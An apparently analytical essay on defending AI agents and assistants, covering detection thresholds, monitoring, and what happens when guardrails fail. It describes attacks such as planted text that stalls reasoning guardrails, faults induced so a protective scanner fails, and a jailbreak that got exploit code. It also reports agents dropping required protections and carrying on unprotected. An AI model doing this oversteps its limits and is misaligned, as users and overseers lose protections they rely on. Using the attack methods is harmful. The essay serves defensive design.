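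p > (Cₖ₊₁ − Cₖ) / ((rₖ − rₖ₊₁)·L)

Suppose that a successful attack on the email assistant costs $50,000 on average. The other figures in this table are invented too.

| Level | Share of the loss that remains | Cost to users per session | Worth entering when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: full service | 100% | $0 | – |
| 1: nothing leaves the account | 20% | $5 | 0.0125% |
| 2: read-only | 5% | $20 | 0.2% |
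| 3: AI off | 0% | $100 | 3.2% |

The Level 1 threshold, for example, is $5 divided by 80% of $50,000, which is 1 in 8,000. All three thresholds are low because the restrictions cost far less than the attack would. An operator who waits until an attack is more likely than not will impose every restriction far too late, including turning the AI off.

The formula compares neighbouring levels, so it works only if the thresholds rise from one level to the next. If Level 2 cost users $90, the formula would give a threshold of 1.1% for Level 2 and 0.4% for Level 3, and Level 2 would never be the best choice. The operator should then compare Levels 1 and 3 directly and skip to Level 3 when suspicion reaches 0.95%.

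### What one flag is worth

To use the rule, the operator has to estimate the probability that a flagged session is an attack. Suppose 1 session in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector flags 80% of attacks and 1% of harmless sessions. Out of a million sessions, 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 80 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless sessions. Only 80 of the 10,079 flagged sessions are attacks, so the probability is about 0.8%.

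When attacks are rare, even a small false positive rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. This base-rate effect is just as strong in other fields. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests language models that check citations, estimates that if 2% of citations were bad, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right.

A flagged session has only a 0.8% chance of being an attack, but that is well above the threshold for Level 2, as we can see from the expected losses per session.

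| Evidence | p | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Best level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | $5 | $6 | $20 | $100 | 0 |
| One flag | 0.8% | $397 | $84 | $40 | $100 | 2 |
| Two independent flags | 39% | $19,513 | $3,908 | $996 | $100 | 3 |

Over the million sessions, moving every flagged session to Level 2 costs users about $200,000 and prevents about $3.8 million in losses. Moving them all to Level 3 instead would cost users about $800,000 more and prevent only another $200,000 in losses. Weak evidence can justify a mild restriction even when it can't justify a shutdown, which is much of the reason for having levels.

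A session's exposure to outside content changes its starting probability of attack. The average session starts at 0.01%, just below the threshold for Level 1. If half of all sessions read outside content and every attack arrives that way, the probability for those sessions doubles to 0.02%, which justifies Level 1 before any detector has fired.

### Real detectors

Published tests suggest that catching 80% of injections at a 1% false positive rate is optimistic for many detectors. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors on 47,611 examples. Two were small classifiers from the Llama Prompt Guard 2 family, one was Jev, a model trained to give probabilities that software can act on, and one was GPT-5.5 acting as a judge. With 1% of harmless inputs flagged, the detectors caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of the attacks.

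If the detector flags 12.5% of attacks, one flag raises the probability of an attack from 0.01% to about 0.12%, which is enough to trigger Level 1 but not Level 2. If it flags only 0.9% of attacks, a flag is not evidence of an attack, because the detector flags harmless text slightly more often.

The test was severe. Almost all the harmless examples came from a benchmark that includes ordinary text resembling attacks, and another benchmark supplied 86% of the attacks. The same detectors would probably raise fewer false alarms on everyday office mail. But nobody in the test adapted attacks to a particular detector, as a determined attacker would.

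Detectors with good overall scores can still make poor triggers. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless prompts from how well it makes decisions under a limit on false positives. In Lan and colleagues' results, GPT-5.5 ranked inputs best overall but caught 8.4% of attacks when false positives were limited to 1%, fewer than Jev caught. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) argues that performance at low false positive rates is what matters when every tool output an agent receives is checked, since nearly all of those outputs are harmless.

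If the detector really catches 80% of attacks, a clean result lowers the probability of an attack in an exposed session from 0.02% to about 0.004%, and the operator can safely lift Level 1. If it catches only 12.5%, the probability falls to about 0.018%, and Level 1 should stay. The decision to close the ways out of the account on exposure alone therefore depends mostly on how often the detector misses attacks. An operator who doesn't know should assume that it misses many.

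Lan and colleagues found that detector scores are not reliable enough to use directly as p. Among the attacks that the larger Prompt Guard model missed, its average estimate of the chance of an attack was 1.1%. Rescaling the scores against labelled examples made them less extreme, but it left their order unchanged and recovered none of the missed attacks at the default threshold.

The classifier's 60% for the white paragraph also depends on how common attacks were in its training examples. Suppose half of them were attacks. A score of 60% then means that such text appears 1.5 times as often in attacks as in harmless pages. With attacks in 1 session out of 10,000, the probability of an attack is only 0.015%, and the right answer is Level 1. Taking the 60% at face value would switch the assistant off, because it is far above 3.2%.

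A reviewer can settle doubtful cases, but good review is hard to get at scale. Lan and colleagues sent GPT-5.5 the inputs that each of the other three detectors classified with the least confidence. To hold missed attacks to 1%, they had to send it more than 91.8% of all inputs, and the combined systems still blocked between 41% and 46% of the harmless ones. These results were partly due to the reviewer's settings, which the team had tuned to avoid misses. On the examples used for tuning, the reviewer flagged 98.6% of harmless inputs.

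A quoted false positive rate also has to refer to the right unit. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) analyses detectors that divide a document into short windows and flag the whole document if any window looks suspicious. With a 1% false positive rate per window, a harmless 2,000-word document with 402 windows has a 98% chance of being flagged (1 − 0.99⁴⁰²). To keep the document's rate at 1%, the rate per window has to be about 0.0025%. An assistant that opens 20 harmless pages in a session, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, will raise at least one in about 18% of such sessions.

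### When a second flag adds little

The 39% for two flags depends on the detectors making unrelated mistakes. Each flag is 80 times as likely in an attack as in a harmless session, so it multiplies the odds of an attack by 80. The odds rise from 1 to 9,999 before any flags to 80 to 9,999 after one and 6,400 to 9,999 after two.

Mistakes made by two prompt-injection detectors are usually correlated. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that trained detectors gave near-certain injection scores to harmless prompts that contained security vocabulary but no instruction to override anything. The detectors had probably learned words and formats that often accompany injections but also appear in security manuals and policy documents. If a supplier's security notice sets off one detector, it will probably set off another with similar training.

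Suppose the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms and confirms 90% of its true ones. The second flag then multiplies the odds by 1.8, and the probability rises from 0.8% to 1.4%, so the assistant should stay at Level 2. Moving to Level 3 would require a second flag that is at least four times as likely when the first was right as when it was wrong.

Checks that look at different things are more likely to reach that figure. One might examine a page's text while another watches whether the assistant, after reading it, tries to write to an address the user never mentioned. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes a set of defences with a 5.7% false positive rate, mostly from harmless text worded like instructions, such as technical documentation. Checking the model's response helped correct these errors. With a 5.7% false positive rate, even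 a detector that caught every attack would raise the probability only from 0.01% to about 0.18%, just short of Level 2.

A stronger second check can also let the first check tolerate more false alarms, because a flag then leads only to a closer look. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ first screens all traffic with a lightweight probe that reads Claude's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it works. Suspicious exchanges go to a more powerful classifier that examines both sides of the conversation. Together, the two stages add about 1% to the compute used.

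### Anthropic's self-assessment

Anthropic also uses the model that held a conversation to detect misuse in it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking it to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude answers with a compact record of whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence reason. The conversation is already in the model's working cache, so the system doesn't have to process it again.

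On Claude Fable 5, at a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The stronger classifier is also a prompted language model, so these figures measure agreement between two AI systems, and misuse that both miss doesn't lower them. The figures also cover misuse in general, where the user is usually the attacker, so they are little evidence of how well self-assessment detects hidden instructions in a web page.

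A Chinese-language account, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), gives more detail. Self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computation needed to run the model, and users never see it. Claude learned the task first from examples written by Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, and then through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct format, categories and priorities. In a test of four model sizes, the share of violations caught at a 1% false positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, detection in those categories hardly fell.

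Self-assessment was much less effective when used for live blocking. According to 凤凰网, it cut attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could immediately see which wording had triggered it and rephrase. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background. Each night the system groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with many serious flags in one day to the safety team. One such investigation found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer. Another, in September, exposed a group using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams.

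Grouping flags by account is a sensible way to handle the base-rate effect. If 1 conversation in 10,000 involves misuse, and a check catches 78% of misuse with a 1% false positive rate, only about 0.8% of its flags are correct, much like the invented detector. Thirty flags on one account in a day are much stronger evidence than a single flag, but they are not independent, since a company that tests software for security flaws will produce many false flags for the same reason. Anthropic's system lets administrators declare such work in the assessment instruction, and Claude then passes the permitted targets and still flags others.

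The software developer O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a prompt clever enough to fool Claude may still be fooling it when it reviews its own reply. A small separate classifier understands less but hasn't been through the same persuasion. Self-assessment improves with model size, which suggests that understanding matters a lot, but a larger model could be better at spotting ordinary misuse and still miss cases where it has been fooled itself. Claude also inherits the blind spots of the model that taught it. Self-assessment is therefore better suited to deciding which accounts need review than to serving as the only trigger for a restriction mid-conversation.

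### When the loss and the attack rate are guesses

Operators can only estimate L and p roughly. The loss from stolen mail might be nothing for one user and ruinous for a lawyer working on a merger, and a few very large losses can dominate the average. The attack rate is even harder to estimate because operators can count only the attacks that somebody noticed. It can also jump within hours when a criminal group starts a new campaign.

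The thresholds are inversely proportional to the assumed loss, L. After one flag, a loss of $5,000 results in Level 1, $50,000 in Level 2 and $500,000 in Level 3. Changing the attack rate has a similar effect on the level. If 1 session in 100,000 is an attack, one flag gives an attack probability of 0.08% and Level 1, rising to 7.4% and Level 3 if the rate is 1 in 1,000.

An error of a factor of ten in the estimate moves the answer by one level. Each threshold in the example is 16 times the one before, so an estimate that is off by a factor of two or three will often still lead to the right level. The operator can also set different values for groups that clearly differ, such as executives and trial accounts, and raise the assumed attack rate for a few days after news of a campaign. When a probability is close to a threshold, the choice between the two levels matters little because their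 expected losses are about the same.

### Claude Fable 5's safety margin

Some operators set the trigger low on purpose. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, has classifiers that screen for dangerous cybersecurity requests and send blocked ones to a fallback model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets these classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this range of requests a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

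The threshold rule partly explains this choice. A successful cyberattack can do enormous damage, while a blocked user still gets an answer from another model, so even a small probability of an attack justifies the block.

The margin also helps protect against attackers who can influence the score. A jailbreak that makes a request look somewhat safer may get it past the boundary, but if the margin is wide, requests just inside the boundary would have done little harm. To get a dangerous request through, the attacker has to change the score much more. The threshold rule alone doesn't account for this, because it relies on nobody having tampered with the flag.

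Anthropic says that the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June had reached only the margin or borderline requests. In one of these jailbreaks, Amazon researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, for one flaw, to write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic found that several less capable models could do the same. But after learning of the research, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both for all users for more than two weeks. An AI company's estimate of L has to include consequences like these, which can be much larger than the direct harm.

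In response, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gives no figure for the increase.

The margin was even wider in biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic and the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade in launch week. An update in August cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The company had rewritten the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it, so the gain came from distinguishing harmless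 questions from risky ones more accurately. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

It is hard to say whether the original biology margin was too wide. Suppose misuse could cost $10 billion, a fallback removes the whole risk, and the weaker answer costs the user $1. The rule then favours a fallback whenever the chance of misuse exceeds 1 in 10 billion. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, so the rule would justify blocking nearly anything. For losses on that scale, the threshold is a policy decision, and it is more useful to ask how quickly the operator can improve the classifier.

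### Research on automated intrusion response

Hammar and Stadler's *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) models a similar trigger in network security, where a defender watches alerts and login attempts and must decide when to act. At each step, the defender uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that an intrusion has begun. The paper proves that one optimal policy is to act as soon as this probability exceeds a fixed threshold.

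The result supports the threshold rule and extends it to decisions made over time. The rule compares harms at a single moment, whereas Hammar and Stadler's defender can also wait for more alerts. Waiting makes sense when each further minute of an intrusion does only a little more damage. It makes less sense for the email assistant, because a single message can accomplish everything the attacker wants.

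*Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2021) models a defender with a fixed number of responses. Each response interrupts service, and the defender incurs a loss for every time step under intrusion. Hammar's thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), shows that the defender should then require stronger evidence, or at least never weaker, as it uses up its responses, provided that heavier alerts are always stronger evidence of an intrusion. This matters less for an AI service's restriction levels, because the service can restrict sessions any number of times. But its human reviewers can handle only a limited number of cases a day, so the operator might reasonably require stronger evidence before calling one as the queue fills.

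Real attackers also react to the defender. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023) treats the problem as a game in which the attacker's best responses also have thresholds. The attacker holds off starting an intrusion while the defender's suspicion is high, and abandons one already under way if suspicion rises far enough. A quiet period after an alarm is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

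These results assume that the defender knows how alerts behave with and without an intrusion. *CSLE* (2026), a research platform, fits the two alert distributions to data. The operator of an AI service can do this for harmless traffic, which is plentiful, but attack traffic changes whenever somebody invents a new way to phrase an injection. The models also need agreed costs. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) sets its threshold for isolating a network at the cost of defence divided by the product of the probability of a successful exploit and the expected loss, which is the rule above for a system with two levels. The result is 21.9%, far higher than the email assistant's thresholds, because isolating a company's network is expensive. In a simulated 100-second breach, the defender's estimate passed this threshold at 58 seconds.

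*A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) considers a defender who can also reset the system before anything seems wrong. If defending and resetting each work only some of the time, and the penalty for resetting is low enough, resetting early is better than waiting to defend, even when defending carries no penalty. For the email assistant, a reset means starting a fresh session without the fetched text. This causes little disruption after many tasks, and an operator with a poor detector may do better to start new sessions routinely than to keep adjusting the threshold.

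## What to do when the safety check itself is unavailable

Sometimes a guardrail returns no answer and so can't set the level of restriction. The service still has to decide whether to send the assistant's next message.

Most of these failures have ordinary causes. A guardrail that is itself a language model needs a network connection and spare computing capacity. Anthropic's error guide for Claude Code, its coding agent, lists overloaded servers, rate limits, timeouts and dropped connections. Anthropic tracks capacity separately for each model, so the guardrail's model can be overloaded while the agent's model runs normally. Claude Code retries many failed requests up to 10 times, waiting longer each time, which should get past a brief fault. Retrying can't fix a lasting problem, such as a cloud account without access to the guardrail's model.

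An attacker can gain from a failed guardrail whichever way the service responds. If the service fails open, a malicious action runs without review. If it fails closed, users lose the service, which may be all that a vandal or an extortionist wants. (Attackers can also get a working guardrail to refuse harmless requests, but in that case the service at least has a verdict.)

### Text that keeps a guardrail busy

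Many newer guardrails are language models that write out an analysis before giving a verdict. They understand context better than keyword filters do, but the time they take depends on what they read. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text in content that agents fetch, such as web pages and code files. The text made the guardrail's analysis 13 to 63 times as long across eight models.

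The attack needs little access, because text that Zhou and colleagues tuned on one small open model also worked on other companies' models without further tuning. Six earlier methods of making language models produce overly long output lengthened the analysis by at most 20%. The guardrail may still reach the right verdict, but the agent has to wait for it at every action for which the guardrail reads the planted text.

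The largest increase came in a test with several cooperating agents, where text planted in a tool's output made the guardrail write 115.8 times as much at the peak and 9.7 times as much on average. The effect also varied by subject, averaging 12.3 times as much for healthcare tasks and 1.3 times for legal ones. Several of the models studied, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are well behind current ones, so the effect on today's guardrails could be larger or smaller.

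### Ten shopping tasks

Zhou and colleagues also compared failing open with failing closed. They built a 10-page online shop and gave a web agent 10 tasks, such as searching, filling a basket, checking out and managing an account. A guardrail called WebGuard reviewed each action before the agent took it. The agent worked once on a clean site and three times on pages with planted text that human shoppers couldn't see.

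| Condition | Tasks completed | What happened to the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean site | 5 of 10 | None timed out |
| Planted text, no time limit on checks | 4 of 10 | The average step took 35 seconds, up from 1.3 |
| Planted text, 30-second limit, then allow | 6 of 10 | 17 timed out, and those actions went ahead |
| Planted text, 30-second limit, then block | 3 of 10 | 34 timed out, out of 55 actions, and the agent could not take those actions |

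Without a time limit, one checkout took almost 22 minutes.

When timeouts allowed the action, the attack weakened protection even though the agent completed one more task than on the clean site. WebGuard sometimes blocks legitimate actions by mistake, and skipping its verdicts removed some of those mistakes. A difference of one task in ten could also be chance. During the checkout task, 10 checks timed out over 11 steps, and the agent filled in payment details and submitted the order without review. The order was the one the user wanted, so it counted as a success. If the page had also contained an instruction to send the goods to a stranger, the guardrail would not have stopped it.

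Blocking on timeout prevented unreviewed purchases, but the agent completed only three tasks, so the attacker had largely denied the service. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins under either policy. However, a payment to the wrong party is worse than a failed order, because the user can usually place the order by hand but may never recover the money.

### Delays that spread to other users

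A stalled check can also delay people whose requests don't contain the planted text. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, a supervising agent handed tasks to four workers that shared a single guardrail, which handled one request at a time. Planted text in one worker's material occupied the guardrail for more than 12 minutes. Throughput fell by 23.3%, and the workers with harmless tasks waited between 113 and 146 seconds. Separate queues would keep one customer's stalled check from delaying everyone else's, but would leave some capacity idle.

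The delay can also persist. When Zhou and colleagues put the text in a code project's introductory file, the time a coding agent spent on security checks for a typical task rose from about 138 seconds to more than 59 minutes. Because the file stays in the project, it would slow down every later session that reads it, including other developers' sessions.

None of the defences in the study solved the problem. A widely used injection classifier gave the planted text less than a 0.1% chance of being an attack, because it reads like ordinary prose. Capping the guardrail's output limits the delay, but if the cap cuts off the analysis before the verdict, the service again has to allow or block the action without one. In the test with cooperating agents, the guardrail used up its allowance and passed malicious content that it would normally have stopped.

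It is less clear whether a more capable guardrail makes things worse. Zhou and colleagues report that stronger reasoning models produced longer loops because they followed the planted text more faithfully. But when they tried the same text on several models, it slowed GPT-4o mini by a factor of 27.6 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, by a factor of only 6.9.

A guardrail trained to give short verdicts seems harder to stall. One such model, ShieldAgent, normally stops after about 170 tokens per check. Zhou and colleagues got much longer output from it only by forcing it to continue past its usual stopping point. An attacker who can only plant text on a page couldn't do that. But a guardrail with little room to reason may miss attacks that depend on context.

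### Agents that carry on without the protection

A time limit determines what the service does when a guardrail fails. But some protections are tools that the agent is supposed to call, and when one of these fails, the agent decides how to respond. For example, if an agent must scan a sales report for confidential data before uploading it and the scanner is down, the agent may look for another scanner or upload the file unscanned.

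*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) studies how often agents drop a protection in this way. The attacker in the study gives the agent no instructions and only has to make the protective tool fail. For instance, if the scanner shares a request quota with a program the attacker controls, the attacker can use up the quota so that the scanner fails while the upload service keeps working.

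The experiment covered seven models and 12 tasks involving file changes, uploads and database queries. Each task had a required protection, such as keeping a copy of a file before changing it. Ma and colleagues ran the tasks with no faults, with random faults, and with faults aimed at the protective tool. They judged the 756 runs by the resulting files, uploads and queries rather than the agents' own accounts. The table covers the runs that ended normally.

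| Condition | Runs | Protection missing for any reason | Protection dropped after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 251 | 33.5% | – |
| Random faults | 247 | 37.2% | 9 runs (3.6%) |
| Targeted faults | 249 | 49.4% | 41 runs (16.5%) |

Agents skipped the protection in a third of the runs without a fault, so the attack accounts for only part of the 49.4%. The last column counts the cases in which an agent dropped the protection after a failure. Targeted faults led to more of these cases than random faults did, partly because targeted faults reached the agents more often.

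Agents dropped the protection after a fault in 50 runs and still completed the task in 39 of them. An operator who tracks only completed tasks would have counted those 39 as successes.

The models behaved very differently. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs with targeted faults. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped the protection after a fault either, but only because it rarely used it. It skipped the protection from the start in 25 of 36 runs. Agents dropped the protection most often on database queries, in 22.2% of targeted runs, compared with 9.5% for file changes. These rates are probably a poor guide to the newest agents, but they show that a model can look safe on one measure and do badly on another.

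Clearer error messages hardly helped. In another 1,296 runs with four of the models, Ma and colleagues varied what the failed tool reported. Agents dropped the protection in 43 of 143 runs after an explicit failure and in 48 of 142 after an unknown status. In 68 runs, agents planned unprotected actions even after a verification tool had correctly reported that the protection was missing. Repeated failures made DeepSeek V4 Pro much more likely to drop the protection (7 of 36 runs after one fault, 20 of 36 with up to three), but not Qwen Plus. An operator therefore can't rely on the agent to stop by itself.

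### How ARGUS keeps the protection in place

Ma and colleagues built a system called ARGUS that lets an agent find a new route to its goal but keeps the conditions attached to each sensitive action. For the sales report, it works like this:

1. The operator writes down what must be true before an upload. Here, the file needs a clean scan and the upload needs valid authorisation. The agent can't change these conditions.
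2. A component called the Security Obligation Manager records which conditions hold, and ties each record to the exact contents of the file and its destination. If the scanner fails, the authorisation still counts and the scan remains outstanding. If somebody edits the file after a scan, the old scan no longer counts.
3. The agent proposes another way to finish, such as using a different scanner. The Recovery Plan Validator rehearses the plan on copies of the files and rejects it if any action would come before its conditions are true.
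4. A plan that passes receives an identifier that works once and only while the files and permissions stay as they were.
5. Just before each real action, the Effect Enforcement Controller checks the conditions again. If any is missing, it blocks the action and tells the agent which one. It applies the same check when the agent calls a tool directly, without a plan.

The order of actions matters in the rehearsal. Two plans can call the same two tools to copy a file and change it, but the backup preserves the original only if the copy comes first.

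Ma and colleagues tested ARGUS in 864 runs, using four models on the same 12 tasks. In half of the runs, the first three calls to the protective tool failed. The agents had either no defence, a version of ARGUS that only blocked unprotected actions, or a version that also explained how to recover. Agents lost the protection in 97 runs without a defence and in none of the 576 scheduled runs with ARGUS.

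When the protective tool failed, blocking alone left a lot of legitimate work unfinished. GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 when it also had help recovering, but this gain is uncertain because its confidence interval reaches zero. With the same help, DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. Qwen Plus gained less, and DeepSeek V4 Pro already completed nearly everything with blocking alone.

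The absence of failures is weaker evidence than it may seem. As Ma and colleagues point out, a correct version of ARGUS should produce zero losses by design, because it blocks every action whose conditions are not true. A run of zeros also can't prove that the true rate is zero. ARGUS covers only the tools that the operator has connected to it, so it will not detect a file that the agent sends some other way.

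Rehearsing plans seems to have contributed little. ARGUS accepted only 23 plans during the experiment, and agents carried out 21 of them, so most of the improvement probably came from telling agents what was missing. A helpful error message is also much easier for operators to build than an isolated rehearsal of every plan.

A separate test covered permissions that changed between planning and action. A version of ARGUS that checked the current permission before each action rejected all 112 outdated actions, while a version that relied on the earlier permission rejected none. Scripts chose the steps, so the test shows that the check works but not how a model would behave with the check in place. If every available scanner is down, even a perfect version of ARGUS can only leave the sales report where it is.

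### What commercial products do by default

The content filter in Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI models, fails open. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, "your request still completes without content filtering." The response carries the usual success code, and the only sign that filtering failed is an error message inside the filter's results. Microsoft advises developers to look for that message, since a developer who checks only the success code will miss the failure. An application that detects the message can fail closed by withholding the unfiltered answer.

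Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, also fails open by default when an organisation connects an external threat detection service. The agent sends the service details of each tool call before making it. If no answer arrives within one second, the agent, in Microsoft's words, "assumes approval" and proceeds. According to the preview documentation, administrators can change the setting for timeouts and errors from "Allow the agent to respond" to "Block the query". A setup guide from the security firm CrowdStrike labels the default option more clearly as "fail-open".

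Microsoft (2026) explains that Defender, its security product, treats every tool call in Copilot Studio as a high-risk event and checks it before it runs. Yet with the default setting, a slow reply is enough to skip that check. The one-second limit is also short for a guardrail that reasons. WebGuard averaged 1.28 seconds per step on Zhou and colleagues' clean site, so a service of that speed would often miss the limit even when nobody was attacking it. Copilot Studio's built-in protections against prompt injection still apply when the external service fails.

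OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to review each tool call and to "fail closed when review is unavailable." It also recommends independent limits on file and network access, which would still apply if the review failed. This is advice for developers to implement in their own applications, not a default that OpenAI sets.

Failing open can be reasonable when the outage is random. With the invented figures for the email assistant, a session with no sign of an attack has an expected cost of $5 at full service and $6 at Level 1, where nothing leaves the account, so staying at full service is slightly cheaper. But an attacker may have caused the outage. If one timeout in 50 comes from an attack, the expected cost is $1,000 at full service, $205 at Level 1 and $70 at Level 2, the read-only level.

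The pattern of timeouts helps an operator tell an outage from an attack. If checks fail for all customers at once, an outage is more likely, though one poisoned page can also stall a shared guardrail. If checks fail on a single page while the rest return promptly, that page is suspect, and the operator can treat the timeout as a detection trigger.

### Allowing only what needs no check

While the guardrail is down, the operator can let the service continue with actions that never needed the guardrail's approval and hold back the rest, rather than allowing or blocking everything.

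In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. According to Anthropic's documentation, most read-only actions and file edits in the user's working folder skip the classifier, with exceptions such as protected files. If an action needs review and the server returns no verdict, Claude Code denies it. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, Claude Code can end the turn. During such a failure, the agent can still read and edit code, but it can't run commands that need the classifier's approval.

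Auto mode is more permissive with reports from subagents, which are helpers that the main agent starts. The classifier normally reviews a subagent's report when it finishes its work. If the classifier is unavailable, Claude Code delivers the report anyway, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. Later actions still need their own approval, which limits the damage, but the note is a weak defence against false information in the report.

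Auto mode also gives an attacker fewer ways to stall the check. Claude Code leaves the results of tool calls out of its requests to the classifier, so text on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. That should stop much of the attack Zhou and colleagues describe, though an attacker may still influence the commands the agent proposes. Leaving out the results also removes context the classifier might have used to recognise a suspicious page.

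Ordinary code must decide which actions need no check, using facts such as the tool, the destination and the amount of money, because an attacker could stall or fool a model that made the choice. As in any degraded mode, the code should allow only the actions on a list and hold all others.

For the shopping agent, the list might look like this:

| Action | While the guardrail is down | Reason |
|---|---|---|
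| Searching the shop and opening its product pages | Allow | Spends nothing and changes nothing on the account |
| Adding items to the basket or removing them | Allow | The user can correct the basket before paying |
| Opening a link to another website | Hold | The address can carry data out |
| Changing the delivery address or password | Hold | Could redirect orders or lock the user out |
| Entering payment details | Hold | The page may pass them on before any order |
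| Placing the order | Hold | Spends money, and refunds can be slow |

Searching is safe only if the agent has little private information to type into the search box. If the agent can also read the user's mail, the operator could limit searches to words from the user's request, or hold them as well. The agent should tell the user that it has not placed the order, because the user could easily mistake a full basket for a finished purchase.

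The service can then retry the held actions when the guardrail recovers, or send them to a simpler check that doesn't read the page. This check might compare the delivery address with those saved in the account and refuse any order above the user's usual spending. These rules would miss some fraud, but text planted in the page can't make them run for 12 minutes.

Asking the user to approve every held action is less useful than it sounds. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, but people who see many prompts are likely to stop reading them. It would be better for a shopping agent to fill the basket and let the user pay on the shop's own checkout page, which shows the total and delivery address.

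Zhou and colleagues did not test this arrangement, so nobody knows how many of their ten tasks it would have saved. The searches and basket tasks could probably have finished, and the checkout would have stopped before payment. The attacker could still delay purchases, but could no longer get an unreviewed payment through by stalling the guardrail. A user at the keyboard would spend an extra minute at the checkout. An agent that shops overnight would have to leave the basket until morning, and the item might sell out before then.

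## Handing flagged requests to a less capable model

When a working guardrail flags a request, the service can pass it to a fallback model instead of refusing it. The fallback is too weak to help much with a serious attack but can still answer an ordinary question. This suits jailbreaks and other misuse, where the danger comes from the model's capabilities. It does little against the theft of private mail, because a leaked message is just as damaging whichever model sends it.

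Anthropic relied on this approach to release Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) argues that an answer from the older Claude Opus 4.8 is "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

### One flagged request

Suppose a developer who maintains a company's login page asks Fable 5 for a test that reproduces a published flaw in it. The purpose is defensive, but the test resembles the code an attacker would want. In Anthropic's own apps, the request goes through these steps:

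1. Classifiers check the request and everything else the model reads. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists memory, files, connected apps and web results, so text that the developer never typed can set them off.
2. A classifier flags the request as offensive cybersecurity and stops Fable 5 from answering.
3. The app sends the same request to Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards and may refuse as well.
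4. If Opus 4.8 answers, the developer sees a notice that the model has changed and a label on the answer naming Opus.
5. The rest of the conversation stays with Opus unless the developer selects Fable 5 again. The old request is still in the conversation, so it may trigger another switch. Editing it often helps.

Users can turn automatic switching off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation and they choose what to do.

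Developers who reach Fable 5 through Anthropic's API get no fallback unless they set one up. Without one, their software receives a refusal with a short explanation and a category such as "cyber" or "bio", though some refusals have no category. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), published on launch day, shows how to detect a block and retry on Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers can let Anthropic's servers retry on a recommended model, name up to three models to try in order, or run the retry in their own software. The response then identifies the model that answered and marks where one model took over from another.

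After a switch, Anthropic's servers send later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. This avoids an attempt that would probably fail again. The servers store the name of the model that answered and a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the start of the conversation, but not its text. The servers don't always follow this routing, so the developer's software has to handle requests that go to Fable 5 again.

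A timer ends the switch to the weaker model after an hour. The suspicious text is still in the history then, but the classifiers check the conversation again when Fable 5 returns. If they were right to flag it the first time, they will probably flag it again. After a false positive, harmless questions go to the weaker model for up to an hour.

### Switching in the middle of an answer

A classifier can also fire after Fable 5 has begun to write. If the developer has no fallback, Anthropic advises discarding the partial answer. With a server-side fallback, the result depends on how the application receives text.

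If the application streams the response, the text already on screen stays there and Opus continues from it. Opus receives that text but not Fable 5's internal reasoning or tool calls from the interrupted answer. If the application waits for a complete response, the servers discard the partial text and Opus starts again from the request.

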